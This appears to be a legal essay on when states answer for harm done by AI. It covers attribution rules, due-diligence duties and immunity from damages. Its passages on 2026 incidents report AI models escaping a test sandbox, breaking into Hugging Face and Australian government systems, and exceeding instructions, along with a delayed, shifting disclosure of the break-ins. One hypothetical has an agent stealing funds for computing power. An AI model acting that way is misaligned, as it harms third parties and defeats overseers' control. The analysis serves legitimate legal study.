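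The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a looser test in the 1999 appeal of Duško Tadić, where the judges had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict. They required only that the state have "overall control" of an organised armed group. The state must have financed or equipped the group and helped to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions, but it need not have ordered each operation. *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a digest from the tribunal's successor body, the IRMCT, contains the key passages.

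The ICJ declined to use the overall control test in 2007 because the Tadić tribunal had been classifying a conflict rather than judging a state, and because, in its view, the looser test would stretch state responsibility too far. *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (Cassese, 2007) discusses both reasons and defends overall control as the right test for organised armed groups. Cassese had been one of the judges in the Tadić appeal. A dissenting opinion in the ICJ (2007) case also preferred overall control, at least where a state and an armed group share the aim of committing international crimes.

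The dispute matters little for AI companies. The Tadić judges reserved the looser test, overall control, for armed forces, militias and paramilitary units. A claimant could try to present a software firm as an organised group because it has managers, rules and a chain of command. But for individuals and for groups without a military organisation, the judges required specific instructions to commit the particular act, or public approval of it afterwards. The woman would gain almost nothing from the looser test, because the triage company is not a military group.

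### Why a licence, a grant or a contract falls short

In the last arrangement, the ministry only licenses the firm, and a private hospital buys the software. The licence does not bring the firm under Article 5, because the Commission excludes activity that the law merely permits as part of general regulation. The licence does not meet Article 8 either, because permission to sell a triage tool is not an instruction to rank a feverish patient fourth out of five.

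A research grant would not make a software company's conduct an act of the state. Years of US subsidies did not make the contras' conduct American, and even the Tadić judges required more than financing. When a public hospital buys the company's tool, the state is responsible for how hospital staff use it. But if the company secretly sells the patients' records, the sale is the company's own act, because the hospital neither ordered nor controlled it.

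The threshold is high, and a government can have a lot of practical influence over a company without reaching it. It might license the firm, fund its research and be its largest customer, yet have no part in the decision that harmed the woman. Governments can therefore avoid responsibility for dangerous work by leaving it to private companies, which is a serious objection to the ICJ's approach. But a much lower threshold would make states responsible for the ordinary mistakes of most regulated businesses. For a licensed hospital, the state's own duty to regulate is usually a better basis for a claim than attribution.

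Under Article 11, the firm's conduct could still become an act of the state if the state later "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. The best-known example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The ICJ found that the militants' occupation was not initially an act of Iran, but became one once Ayatollah Khomeini had announced a policy of keeping the hostages and other Iranian authorities had followed it.

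A minister who tells parliament that the triage tool saves lives has endorsed it, but that is not enough for adoption under Article 11, because governments routinely endorse things without taking responsibility for them. Adoption would be more plausible if the ministry reviewed the woman's complaint, declared the ranking to be government policy and ordered the hospital to keep using it. A government can also adopt conduct that it regrets and tried to prevent, provided that it clearly accepts responsibility. A minister who wants to answer for a licensed hospital's mistake can therefore do so under Article 11, but the woman cannot use the article to force a minister to accept responsibility.

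### Private companies that hack for the government

In August 2026 the United States created a programme that comes close to a textbook case of Article 8. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum, allows vetted American companies to spy on foreign cybercriminals' computers and to disrupt or destroy them. A company can propose an operation, but two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review it and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. The company then works on the government's behalf and under its supervision.

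On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was preparing to fill the programme's top posts, while payment and protections for the companies remained unresolved.

If the programme works as planned, an approved operation will meet even the ICJ's strict test, because officials will have directed that particular operation. The United States could hardly disown an attack on a target its own directors had approved in writing, even if it turned out to be the wrong target. Such mistakes are foreseeable. Under the memorandum, officials are to assume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, so a company could unknowingly disrupt a foreign state agency with American approval.

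Not everything a participating company does will be attributable to the state. The memorandum leaves companies free to carry on other lawful defensive work, and their ordinary commercial business remains private. A company that attacked a criminal group without waiting for approval would be acting outside the instructions. The state might still be responsible if it had effective control of the operation in some other way, or if it adopted the attack afterwards.

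Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum does not exclude AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human input. It describes how, earlier in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to contain them during a test and broke into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI did not intend the break-ins and was running its own test, so Article 8 gives no reason to attribute them to the United States. The answer could be different if the models had been working on an operation that the two directors had approved.

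### An AI agent that exceeds its instructions

Under Article 7, when an organ or a body with governmental authority acts in that capacity, its conduct counts as the state's even if it exceeds its authority or disobeys orders. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was held responsible because the officers had used their official status and the means that came with it.

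If a public hospital's managers set its AI system to ignore stigmatising labels and the system uses them anyway, the hospital has still ranked the patient in its official capacity, so the ranking is still an act of the state. Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity, reaches a similar conclusion about governments that deploy AI in cyber operations. He relies on Article 7 and on the argument that a government which deploys such a system takes responsibility for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. However, Article 7 does not require foreseeability, and the Commission treats attribution separately from whether the state broke an obligation. A government that could not have foreseen the mistake may have a defence, but the act is still attributed to the state.

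The harder cases involve private firms, because Article 7 does not extend to people whose conduct is attributable only under Article 8. According to the Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party does not generally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. Attribution depends on whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. But if the state had effective control of the operation, the act remains attributable even if the party ignored a particular instruction.

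Suppose a company in the American programme is approved to disable a fraud ring's server abroad and gives the job to an AI agent. The agent also wipes the records of a clinic that rents space on the same server. That damage is probably incidental to the mission, so the United States would be responsible for it. If the agent instead breaks into an unrelated bank to steal money for more computing power, the government has a much stronger argument that the theft went beyond what it had authorised.

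The claimant has two replies. One is to argue that the company falls under Article 5, so that Article 7 applies and it no longer matters that the company exceeded its authority. Disrupting criminals is normally police work, and the programme's operations take place as part of federal law enforcement. But Article 5 requires the law to give the company governmental authority, while the memorandum has the companies act under the government's authority and control. That fits Article 8 better than Article 5, though a court could disagree.

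The other reply is that the government had effective control throughout. The White House memorandum requires procedures that ensure the government's "complete oversight and control" of the companies' performance. This would make it harder for the government to argue later that it had lost control, but a promise of control is only evidence that control existed. Written approval comes before the operation, and a company that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits must stop and notify the government. An AI agent could do a lot of damage before that discovery. The Commission's 2001 commentary also excludes conduct that "escaped from the State's direction or control", which could describe the conduct of an AI agent.

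Boutin considers a more radical solution for future systems that act beyond meaningful human control. The law could treat the AI system itself as the state's agent under Article 8, with no human in between, and perhaps apply Article 7 to its excesses. Boutin has reservations because this would support the idea that machines are independent agents with their own legal status, and prefers to keep people responsible for deploying them. This approach works well when a soldier or a public hospital manager deploys the system, but less well when a contractor does, because the contractor's decision is attributable to the state only if Article 5 or Article 8 already covers it.

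Better supervision would make attribution easier to prove. Just Security recommends that the programme monitor AI agents in real time, keep tamper-proof logs and let operators shut the agents down. Officials with access to these tools would find it difficult to deny that they controlled the operation, and the logs would show what they knew and when. A government that chose not to supervise the agents would have a better defence under Article 8, but this failure could itself breach a duty to prevent harm.

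## The duty to prevent harm by private AI companies

A state can break international law even when nobody has acted in its name. If the law required it to regulate a private company and it did not, the state is responsible for that failure. The hard part for the injured woman is showing that such a duty existed.

The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), issued in July at the UN General Assembly's request, explains what states must do about climate change. Some participants had argued that a state is not responsible for gases that private actors emit. The court replied in paragraph 427 that the wrongful act is the state's breach of its own duty to protect the climate, rather than the emission itself. A state can breach that duty by failing to take appropriate action, and also by licensing companies to explore for fossil fuels or by subsidising fossil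 fuels. Under paragraph 428, states must regulate private companies, so a court attributes to the state only its own "failure to exercise regulatory due diligence" and need not decide whether the companies' conduct is attributable to the state.

A licence therefore matters more for the duty to prevent harm than for attribution. Issuing a licence is an act of the state, and so is issuing one without conditions on software, so the woman could complain about the licence instead of the ranking.

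In exchange, she has to prove more about what the government did wrong. Under the climate opinion, she has to show that it failed to take the measures within its power to prevent significant harm. The advisory opinion is not binding, but the court based it on rules it had applied in binding judgments since 1949.

### A minefield, an embassy and a pulp mill

In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched the strait so closely that nobody could have mined it without Albania's knowledge, and Albania had not warned the ships. The climate opinion repeats the principle that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

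In the Corfu Channel case, the judges let Britain prove by inference that Albania knew about the mines in its waters, though they did not presume knowledge from the mines' location alone. They allowed inference because one government can hardly collect evidence inside another's territory. A government that complains about a foreign AI developer has the same difficulty, because the test logs, the internal emails and the officials who may have read them are all in the developer's home country.

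The 1980 judgment on the Tehran embassy found Iran responsible even for the period before its leaders endorsed the occupation. Iranian authorities knew that the embassy needed protection, because its staff had called for help. They had the means to protect it, having ended an earlier attack in February 1979, but this time they did nothing.

*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned a pulp mill that a Finnish company had built on the Uruguayan side of a river between Uruguay and Argentina. The ICJ held that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor both private and public operators. The court found that Uruguay had breached a treaty with Argentina by authorising the project without first informing Argentina through the proper channel, but that Argentina had not proved that the mill polluted the river unlawfully. A state can therefore breach a duty to give notice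 even if nobody proves any damage.

The duty to prevent harm had grown considerably by the time of Uruguay's case. Albania only had to pass on a warning, and Iran only had to send guards, but Uruguay had to run a permanent system of permits and inspections. AI needs something closer to Uruguay's system, because a government cannot send the police to stop a triage error that nobody has noticed.

### What a diligent government has to do

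The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm. Under the climate opinion, courts are to weigh the harm's probability and severity together, and to expect more of a state as either increases. A state must also seek information about the risk. It fails to exercise due diligence if it ignores plausible signs of danger, and it may not delay prevention merely because the science is uncertain. For example, if researchers had already published tests in which triage software ranked patients wrongly, a health ministry using such software could not defend itself by saying that no patient had complained.

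How much a state must do also depends on its capacity. The court expects more of a country with a developed economy and experienced institutions, and accepts that a country that lacks the resources to obtain and use scientific information may not be at fault for failing to act on it. Limited means do not excuse undue delay, however. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, can find out far more about their models than a country whose only link to them is a hospital's subscription. But the second country could at least tell the hospital to test the software on its past patients' records.

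The climate opinion also calls for suitable rules, including legislation, administrative procedures and a way to enforce them. It allows courts to judge a state by non-binding standards as well, including recommended technical practices. If most well-run hospitals followed a voluntary standard for testing triage tools, a court could ask why the government had not required the others to follow it.

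Governments can't examine every installation of every AI product, and the court did not suggest in its opinion that they must. It thought it reasonable for states to assess many kinds of climate-related activity through general procedures, as long as they also assess particularly significant projects individually. An AI regulator could similarly test a triage product once for all the clinics that buy it, and save individual assessments for a large hospital network or experiments with the most capable models.

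The court also required effective monitoring and enforcement. A rule that every hospital must test its software would not satisfy this part of the duty if the ministry never asked to see a test result.

The climate opinion also addresses harm that comes from many sources, each of them tiny. The court said that the combined effect of many private activities can create a risk of significant harm, even if nobody can determine each state's share, and that states must assess such combined effects. By analogy, a ministry could not ignore injuries at 5,000 clinics just because each clinic injures only one patient a year.

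### The duty to protect people at home

All three ICJ judgments concerned duties that states owe each other. The woman in the triage case is in her own country, so she needs a different source of law. Human rights treaties provide one, because they require states to protect people against threats from private actors as well as from officials.

The European Court of Human Rights set the best-known test in *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and eventually shot him and killed his father. The family argued that the police had received enough warnings to prevent it. The court held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person from someone else's crime, and did not take reasonable steps within their powers. The Osmans lost on that point because the judges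 did not think the police should have realised at any decisive moment that the family's lives were in danger.

The woman's claim would probably fail the *Osman* test too, because no regulator could have known that she in particular would arrive with a fever on a certain night. The test suits cases where the government has been told about a specific danger, for instance if inspectors knew that one hospital's tool was misranking infected patients that week.

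*KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024) concerned Switzerland's system of climate regulation. An association of older Swiss women complained that weak climate policy exposed its members to dangerous heat. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life because its rules had critical gaps, including the lack of any quantified limit on national emissions, and it had missed its earlier targets. The judges rejected the argument that one country's contribution is too small to matter. They left Switzerland considerable freedom over how to cut emissions, but much less over whether to have a working plan.

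The same judges allowed the association to challenge the system but dismissed the complaints of four women who belonged to it, because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough. A patients' group might have a similar advantage over any single patient in a case about untested software, although the court stressed that it was making its rules on associations for climate change.

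Hospitals provide a closer precedent. In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v Portugal* (2017), about a man who died after a routine operation, the European Court of Human Rights said that states must have rules that compel public and private hospitals to protect patients' lives. States must also make these rules work in practice through supervision and enforcement. But where such a system exists, an ordinary medical mistake does not violate the right to life, and the court found no violation in Portugal's system of regulation.

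The woman's prospects under these cases depend on what safeguards her government had in place. If it had rules for clinical software and inspected hospitals occasionally, the wrong ranking is an ordinary mistake, for which she has to sue the hospital. If no rule required anyone to test a tool that decides how long emergency patients wait, her complaint is about the regulatory system, and she has a real argument. She also has to live in a country that has accepted such a duty, and the European court has no authority over the United States.

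### The break-ins at Hugging Face and in Australia

Two incidents in 2026 raised the same issue between states. Both involved models that OpenAI was testing or training, so OpenAI was the deployer as well as the developer.

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the models exploited a weakness in another company's software to get out of a closed test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to get secret information they could use in the evaluation. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried it out.

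By then an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government system, though nobody in Australia knew. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

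OpenAI found the incident while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, uses to collect security tips from the public. The agency's staff first noticed the email the next day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

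IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's findings about three other public bodies. OpenAI's agents had used an exposed access key to query the reporting system of Victoria's health information agency, and had obtained configuration files and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. The material they took from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public. OpenAI found no access to medical records at any of the four bodies.

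OpenAI's account also changed. The email of 10 September, which Information Age quotes, mentioned no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or similar keys). The later statement, which IT-Online summarises, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and for how the company handled it. A regulator relying on the first email would have misjudged the incident, which is a practical argument for monitoring by someone other than the company.

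### What the United States knew, and when

Australia has no obvious claim against the United States based on attribution, so it would have to rely on what the US government itself did or failed to do, and much would depend on the dates.

*OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (Otto, 2026) reports on an OpenAI technical analysis that traced the behaviour to the month before the Australian break-in. That is when the behaviour developed, not necessarily when anyone noticed it. Even if OpenAI had noticed, that would not mean its government knew.

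American officials had some warning before June. Anthropic had disclosed earlier in the year that a researcher told an early version of its Mythos model to escape from an isolated computer and send a message. As Metz recounts, the model did so and then went further than the researcher had asked, gaining broad access to the internet. The US government was also worried about such abilities, and by July it had temporarily restricted OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Czech site natoaktual.cz, which summarised a Washington Post report. But the restrictions were meant to keep America's adversaries from misusing the models, and a government can take that danger seriously without expecting a model to break into a foreign health department while looking up spending on skin medicines.

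Whether these warnings were enough depends on which version of the duty applies. Under *Corfu Channel*, Australia would have to show that the United States knew what was happening on its territory, and nothing public suggests that it knew in June. The climate opinion's precautionary approach requires some response to plausible indications of a risk. The Mythos disclosure was arguably such an indication, although Mythos was at first following the researcher's instructions.

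By 23 July at the latest, the US government knew that an AI model could leave a test and break into an outside organisation. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* reports that a White House official told Reuters that day that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, had been briefed on the Hugging Face break-in. A diligent government would then have asked OpenAI and other developers whether any of their models had done this before. It could have set a deadline for their answers and required them to tell anyone affected.

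Such an order could not have prevented the June break-in, but it could have led to an earlier warning. OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident for at least 29 days before it emailed Services Australia. If OpenAI had been required to report to the US government by mid-August, and the government had passed the report on, Australia could have closed the portal almost a month earlier. No public evidence shows when the US government learned of the Australian break-in. If officials knew in August and said nothing, their position would be similar to Albania's. If they found out from the news in September, Australia could argue only that they should have asked.

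Before June, the United States could have required developers to keep models under test away from live websites, or to promptly review what the models did there. A rule about products on the market would not have covered the Medicare agent, which IT-Online describes as an experimental, internal-only model that lacked the full safeguards of public ones. OpenAI says it gives models such tasks to teach them to find and interpret public information, and stricter isolation would make that harder to practise. Developers might use stored copies of websites for much of this training, but it would be less realistic.

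It is less certain that American officials had the legal power to impose such rules. The Russian news agency TASS reported that on 23 July two members of Congress introduced a bill to let the federal government switch off AI models that pose a threat. The bill suggests that they thought existing powers fell short. Under international law, however, the duty includes passing legislation, so a gap in a state's own laws is not a defence. The better defence is that Congress could not reasonably have written and passed a law in the few weeks between the Hugging Face disclosure and the email to Australia, but that excuse gets weaker every month.

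### What Australia lost and what it could claim

Australia's losses were modest. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said officials had closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since published it. Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network. That leaves the cost of the clean-up and several investigations, and the fact that a foreign company's software entered a government system without permission.

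That may not be significant harm under the climate opinion. Australia would do better to rely on *Corfu Channel*, which is about violations of a state's rights and sets no minimum amount of damage. But Australia would then have to show that entering the portal violated one of its rights. Governments disagree about whether breaking into a foreign state's computers violates that state's sovereignty if nothing is damaged, and here the intruder belonged to a private company.

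If Australia won those arguments, it could ask the United States to acknowledge the breach, pay for the clean-up and give assurances that it would regulate such tests in future. To get compensation, Australia would have to prove that American inaction caused the costs. Assurances would be more useful to Australia, because its losses were small and the tests continue. Australia could take the case to the ICJ only if the United States consented, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua had sued it.

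Australia has not publicly made any such claim. Albanese met President Trump in New York the same week and declined to say whether they had discussed the break-in, according to TVN24's *AI po raz pierwszy włamało się do rządowego systemu*. The government complained to OpenAI, then turned to its own laws. In November it accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says AI companies would have to report immediately when their models "go rogue", and open them to evaluation. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* says only that the government has agreed to consider the reporting duty. Legislation is due in 2027.

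Diplomacy probably explains much of this restraint, but a legal claim would also have drawn attention to Australia's own weak oversight. The country had "no federal oversight of AI models", as the University of Sydney's Rebecca Johnson, who specialises in evaluating AI, put it in The Straits Times (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*). Australia's security agencies had also failed to notice the intrusion until OpenAI told them. These failures would not excuse the United States, which was much better placed to supervise OpenAI, but they suggest that few governments were meeting the standard of diligence Australia would have had to invoke.

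A claim about a later incident might be stronger. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported a further disclosure on 2 October. If that break-in happened before the Hugging Face disclosure in July, it would add little to the first claim, but if it happened afterwards, the United States could not say that nobody had warned it.

### Whether a duty from climate law covers AI

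All of this assumes that the duty in the climate opinion extends to AI, which the United States could dispute. The opinion is about the environment, where states have accepted a duty of prevention for decades, and the court relied on many earlier environmental cases. No court has applied the duty to an AI developer. However, the underlying idea, that a state must not ignore serious harm to others from its territory, is older and broader than environmental law. *Corfu Channel* was about mines, and *Tehran* was about an embassy.

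Governments disagree about whether the duty to prevent harm applies to computer intrusions. In 2015 a UN expert group that included the United States agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means, but called this a voluntary norm. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan say international law already imposes a duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Britain and Israel have said they do not see enough state practice to establish one.

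Even lawyers who support a binding duty tend to define it narrowly. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential restatement by an international group of experts, limits it to operations with serious adverse consequences for another state. The duty is mostly to stop an operation once the state knows about it, and the experts did not accept a general duty to take preventive measures. On that view, the United States did not breach the duty in June, because the intrusion was over before any official could have heard of it and its consequences were not serious.

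Australia's published position is not much wider. Australia says that a state should take reasonable steps to end a wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows about the act and is able to end it. It also says that no state can be expected to prevent every misuse of the computers on its territory. Australia would have to ask for more than it has so far said the law requires if it wanted to blame the United States for not regulating OpenAI in advance.

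The United States has its own reason not to rely too heavily on the defence that due diligence in cyberspace is only voluntary. If it is voluntary, other countries that host AI developers have no legal duty to stop those developers' agents from breaking into American systems.

Harm from AI is also harder to measure than countries' contributions to climate change. The ICJ could say that responsibility for climate change is workable partly because scientists can calculate each country's past and present emissions, and because states have to report them. Nobody keeps a comparable record of harm from AI. According to Information Age, OpenAI identified the Medicare incident only after retrospectively reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs. An outside agency could not have done that without the company's logs.

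The lack of measurement affects some AI cases more than others. Climate lawyers need national totals because every country's emissions mix in one atmosphere. The Medicare break-in had a single source, which OpenAI has admitted, so it is easier than climate change in that respect. A case in which thousands of hospitals each misrank a few patients is much more like climate change. A claimant would want to know how many hospitals use the tool and how often it is wrong, but in most countries nobody has collected those figures.

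The United States could also argue that a state cannot prevent harm that no one can predict. According to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the developers had not anticipated the escape that preceded the Hugging Face attack. If the people who built the models did not expect it, it seems harsh to say that a government should have. New models may also behave in ways that no earlier incident suggests.

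Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, replied in the same article that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent, but companies sued later could not, because foreseeing such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Calo was discussing lawsuits against companies, but his reasoning also applies to governments, since both *Osman* and the climate opinion count what a state should have known as well as what it did know.

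Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three websites during tests. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that by October OpenAI was saying its agents had affected dozens of third parties, by bypassing security controls or in other ways. Britain's AI Security Institute had documented agents from both companies taking unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. OpenAI had also scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model did not reliably stay within the scope of a task or ask for authorisation. A developer could therefore test for at least some of this behaviour, and a government could have required such tests.

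None of this helps Australia with the June break-in, which happened before the one at Hugging Face but became public after it. The Hugging Face case therefore could not have been a warning. The later disclosures matter for what governments have to do next, and only for similar risks. A state that knows models break into websites during tests has notice that more break-ins may follow, but notice that a triage tool gives too much weight to an old label on a patient's record has to come from medical studies.

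If a state's duty depends on what it knows, incident reports can create legal obligations, and a cautious government might prefer not to receive them. A developer's home state would have the most to gain from not knowing. The climate opinion partly addresses this problem by making the search for information part of due diligence. If the duty applies to AI at all, a government that declined to collect reports to avoid knowing about the next break-in would already be breaching that part of it.

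## Claiming compensation from a state that failed to regulate

A government can breach its duty to regulate and still owe an injured person nothing. To get compensation, the claimant would normally have to sue in their own country's courts, and many national laws protect a regulator even when it has been careless. A claimant who overcomes that protection must also show that proper regulation would have prevented the injury. Courts worked out most of these rules in cases about aircraft, vaccines, banks and medicines.

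### Immunity for policy choices in the United States

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for negligence by its employees. One of the immunities Congress kept, the *discretionary function exception*, bars claims over how an agency or official uses discretion or fails to use it, even if they abuse it. Cass (1987) found the exception's text and history hard to interpret, but quotes a congressional statement that it should rule out such claims against regulatory agencies.

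In *Varig Airlines* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected two claims against the government over aircraft fires. The first arose from a 1973 fire in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Smoke and toxic gases killed most of the passengers. Safety rules required waste bins that could contain a fire. The airline and the victims' families claimed that the lavatory's bin could not, and that the government had been negligent when it certified the design in 1958. The second claim concerned an air taxi that burned in mid-air after a company had installed a petrol heater badly.

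The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) only spot-checked manufacturers' work. It had fewer than 400 engineers, while one manufacturer estimated that a single wide-body jet required about 300,000 drawings. There was no evidence that an inspector had ever looked at the bin or the heater. The court held that an agency makes a policy choice when it decides how closely to supervise private companies, because it has to weigh safety against staff and money. It said judges should not "second-guess" that choice in a lawsuit for damages. An AI regulator that tested one triage product in ten would probably have the same protection if the woman's hospital had bought an untested one.

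In *Berkovitz* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that the exception covered everything regulators do. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the law required.

The court set out a two-step test. A judge first asks whether the official had a choice. If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed exactly what to do, the official had none, and the government has no immunity if the official disobeyed it. If the official did have a choice, the judge then asks whether it was the kind that rests on public policy considerations, and the exception applies only if it was.

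The family also objected to the release of the batch of vaccine. The regulations allowed officials to test every batch but did not require it, so a decision to test only some would have been immune. But the family alleged that the agency had adopted a policy of testing all batches and blocking any that failed, and that its staff had knowingly released a bad one. If so, the staff had no discretion and the immunity would not apply. The court let both claims go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true.

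Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court made the exception harder to overcome in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). Federal officials had pushed out the managers of a Texas savings institution, recommended replacements, and then advised on matters as small as salary disputes. Its largest shareholder sued for $100 million, and an appeal court agreed that officials who help run a business are no longer making policy. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that day-to-day decisions can be discretionary too. If the law gives an official discretion, judges must presume that the official used it for reasons of policy, regardless of what the official was actually thinking.

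Suppose the FDA had cleared the triage tool. If a statute required the agency to obtain test results on infected patients first and it did not, the woman could get past the exception. If the statute told the agency to clear any tool it considered reasonably safe, she probably could not, however poor its judgement was. If Congress had passed no law on such tools, there would have been no specific duty for officials to breach. American law therefore has the odd effect of making the government easier to sue when the legislature has written a precise safety rule than when it has written none.

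Even without the exception, she would need a rule of state law that makes a private person liable for the same negligence. In the *Varig* cases, the appeal court had found one in California's "Good Samaritan" rule, under which someone who takes on a safety inspection may be liable for doing it negligently.

The exception may be narrower in future. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025), an analysis for Congress, describes a case in which FBI agents raided the wrong family's house after a satellite navigation device misdirected them. A lower court had dismissed the negligence claims because agents have discretion over how they prepare for a raid. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether that was right. But Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote that the exception should cover only the kind of policy judgement it was designed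 to protect. On that reading, an official who misread a triage tool's test results would have a weaker defence.

People injured outside the United States cannot use the Act, because it excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion even where the careless decision was made in America. A patient in Thessaloniki could not sue the US government for failing to supervise an American developer, even if an official in Washington had broken a mandatory rule.

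The woman might bring a constitutional claim instead, but she would probably lose under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *DeShaney v. Winnebago Cty. Soc. Servs. Dept* (1989). Hospital staff repeatedly told a Wisconsin county that they suspected someone was beating a small boy, Joshua DeShaney. A caseworker visited each month, wrote down the injuries she saw and did nothing more. In 1984 his father beat him so badly that he suffered severe brain damage. The majority held that the Constitution limits what the state may do to people and does not generally oblige it to protect them from one another, even if officials know of the danger.

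The exception is for people in custody, such as prisoners and involuntary psychiatric patients, because the state has taken away their ability to look after themselves. The woman went to a private hospital voluntarily, so the exception would not cover her. The court left individual American states free to create a duty to protect under their own law, though many have kept immunity for discretionary decisions.

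### Rights under European Union law

European Union (EU) law can require a state to pay compensation for failing to legislate, at least when the state had already committed to doing so. Andrea Francovich worked for an Italian electronics firm that paid him only occasionally. He won a judgment against it for about 6 million lire, but the bailiff found nothing to seize. A European directive, which each member state must turn into national law, required a scheme to pay workers whose employers became insolvent. Italy had missed the October 1983 deadline, and workers could not rely on the directive directly because it did not specify who would pay.

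In *Andrea Francovich and Danila Bonifaci and others v Italian Republic* (1991), the European Court of Justice held that a state must compensate people for such a failure on three conditions. The directive must be meant to give individuals rights, its text must make clear what those rights are, and the state's failure must have caused the loss. Where a national legislature has wide discretion, the breach must also be "sufficiently serious", a requirement from a 1996 judgment that CVCE's *EU law enforcement and remedies* summarises.

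Many claims against regulators fail the condition about individual rights. Peter Paul and two other savers lost deposits worth between about €34,000 and €67,000 when a German bank failed in 1997. Germany had introduced a compulsory deposit guarantee three years late, and a court awarded each of them the directive's guaranteed minimum of €20,000 for the delay. They blamed the rest of their losses on the bank supervisor, which had examined the bank in 1991 and 1995 but did not close it until after a third examination in 1997.

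German law provided that the banking supervisor acted only in the public interest, so it owed no duty to individual savers. In *Paul and Others* (2004), the European Court of Justice found this compatible with EU law, even if the supervisor had done its job badly. The banking directives aimed to protect depositors, among other things, but that did not give them a right to compensation for poor supervision. Several other countries had similar immunities, which governments justified by the complexity of bank supervision and the number of interests a supervisor has to protect.

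The same court extended this reasoning to public health in 2022. According to Richelle (2023), it decided in *C-61/21 Ministre de la Transition écologique* that the EU's air-quality limits have the general purpose of protecting health, and that people made ill by a breach cannot claim compensation from the state under them. The EU has since rewritten the air-quality directive and added a right to compensation, so legislators can close this gap if they choose to.

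The two judgments suggest that a claimant harmed by AI needs more than a law that aims to protect safety. The EU's AI Act is meant to protect health and safety, but so were the air-quality limits. If a member state supervised triage tools badly, the woman would have to find a provision that entitles patients to something definite, as the directive entitled savers to €20,000.

### How France shared the loss over Mediator

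French law was more generous to patients who took Mediator, a drug that the company Servier sold from the 1970s, partly for overweight people with diabetes. The body turns Mediator's active ingredient into norfenfluramine, which it also makes from fenfluramines, a group of appetite suppressants. Because fenfluramines were dangerous, the French authorities restricted them in 1995 and suspended them in 1997, but they did not suspend Mediator until November 2009.

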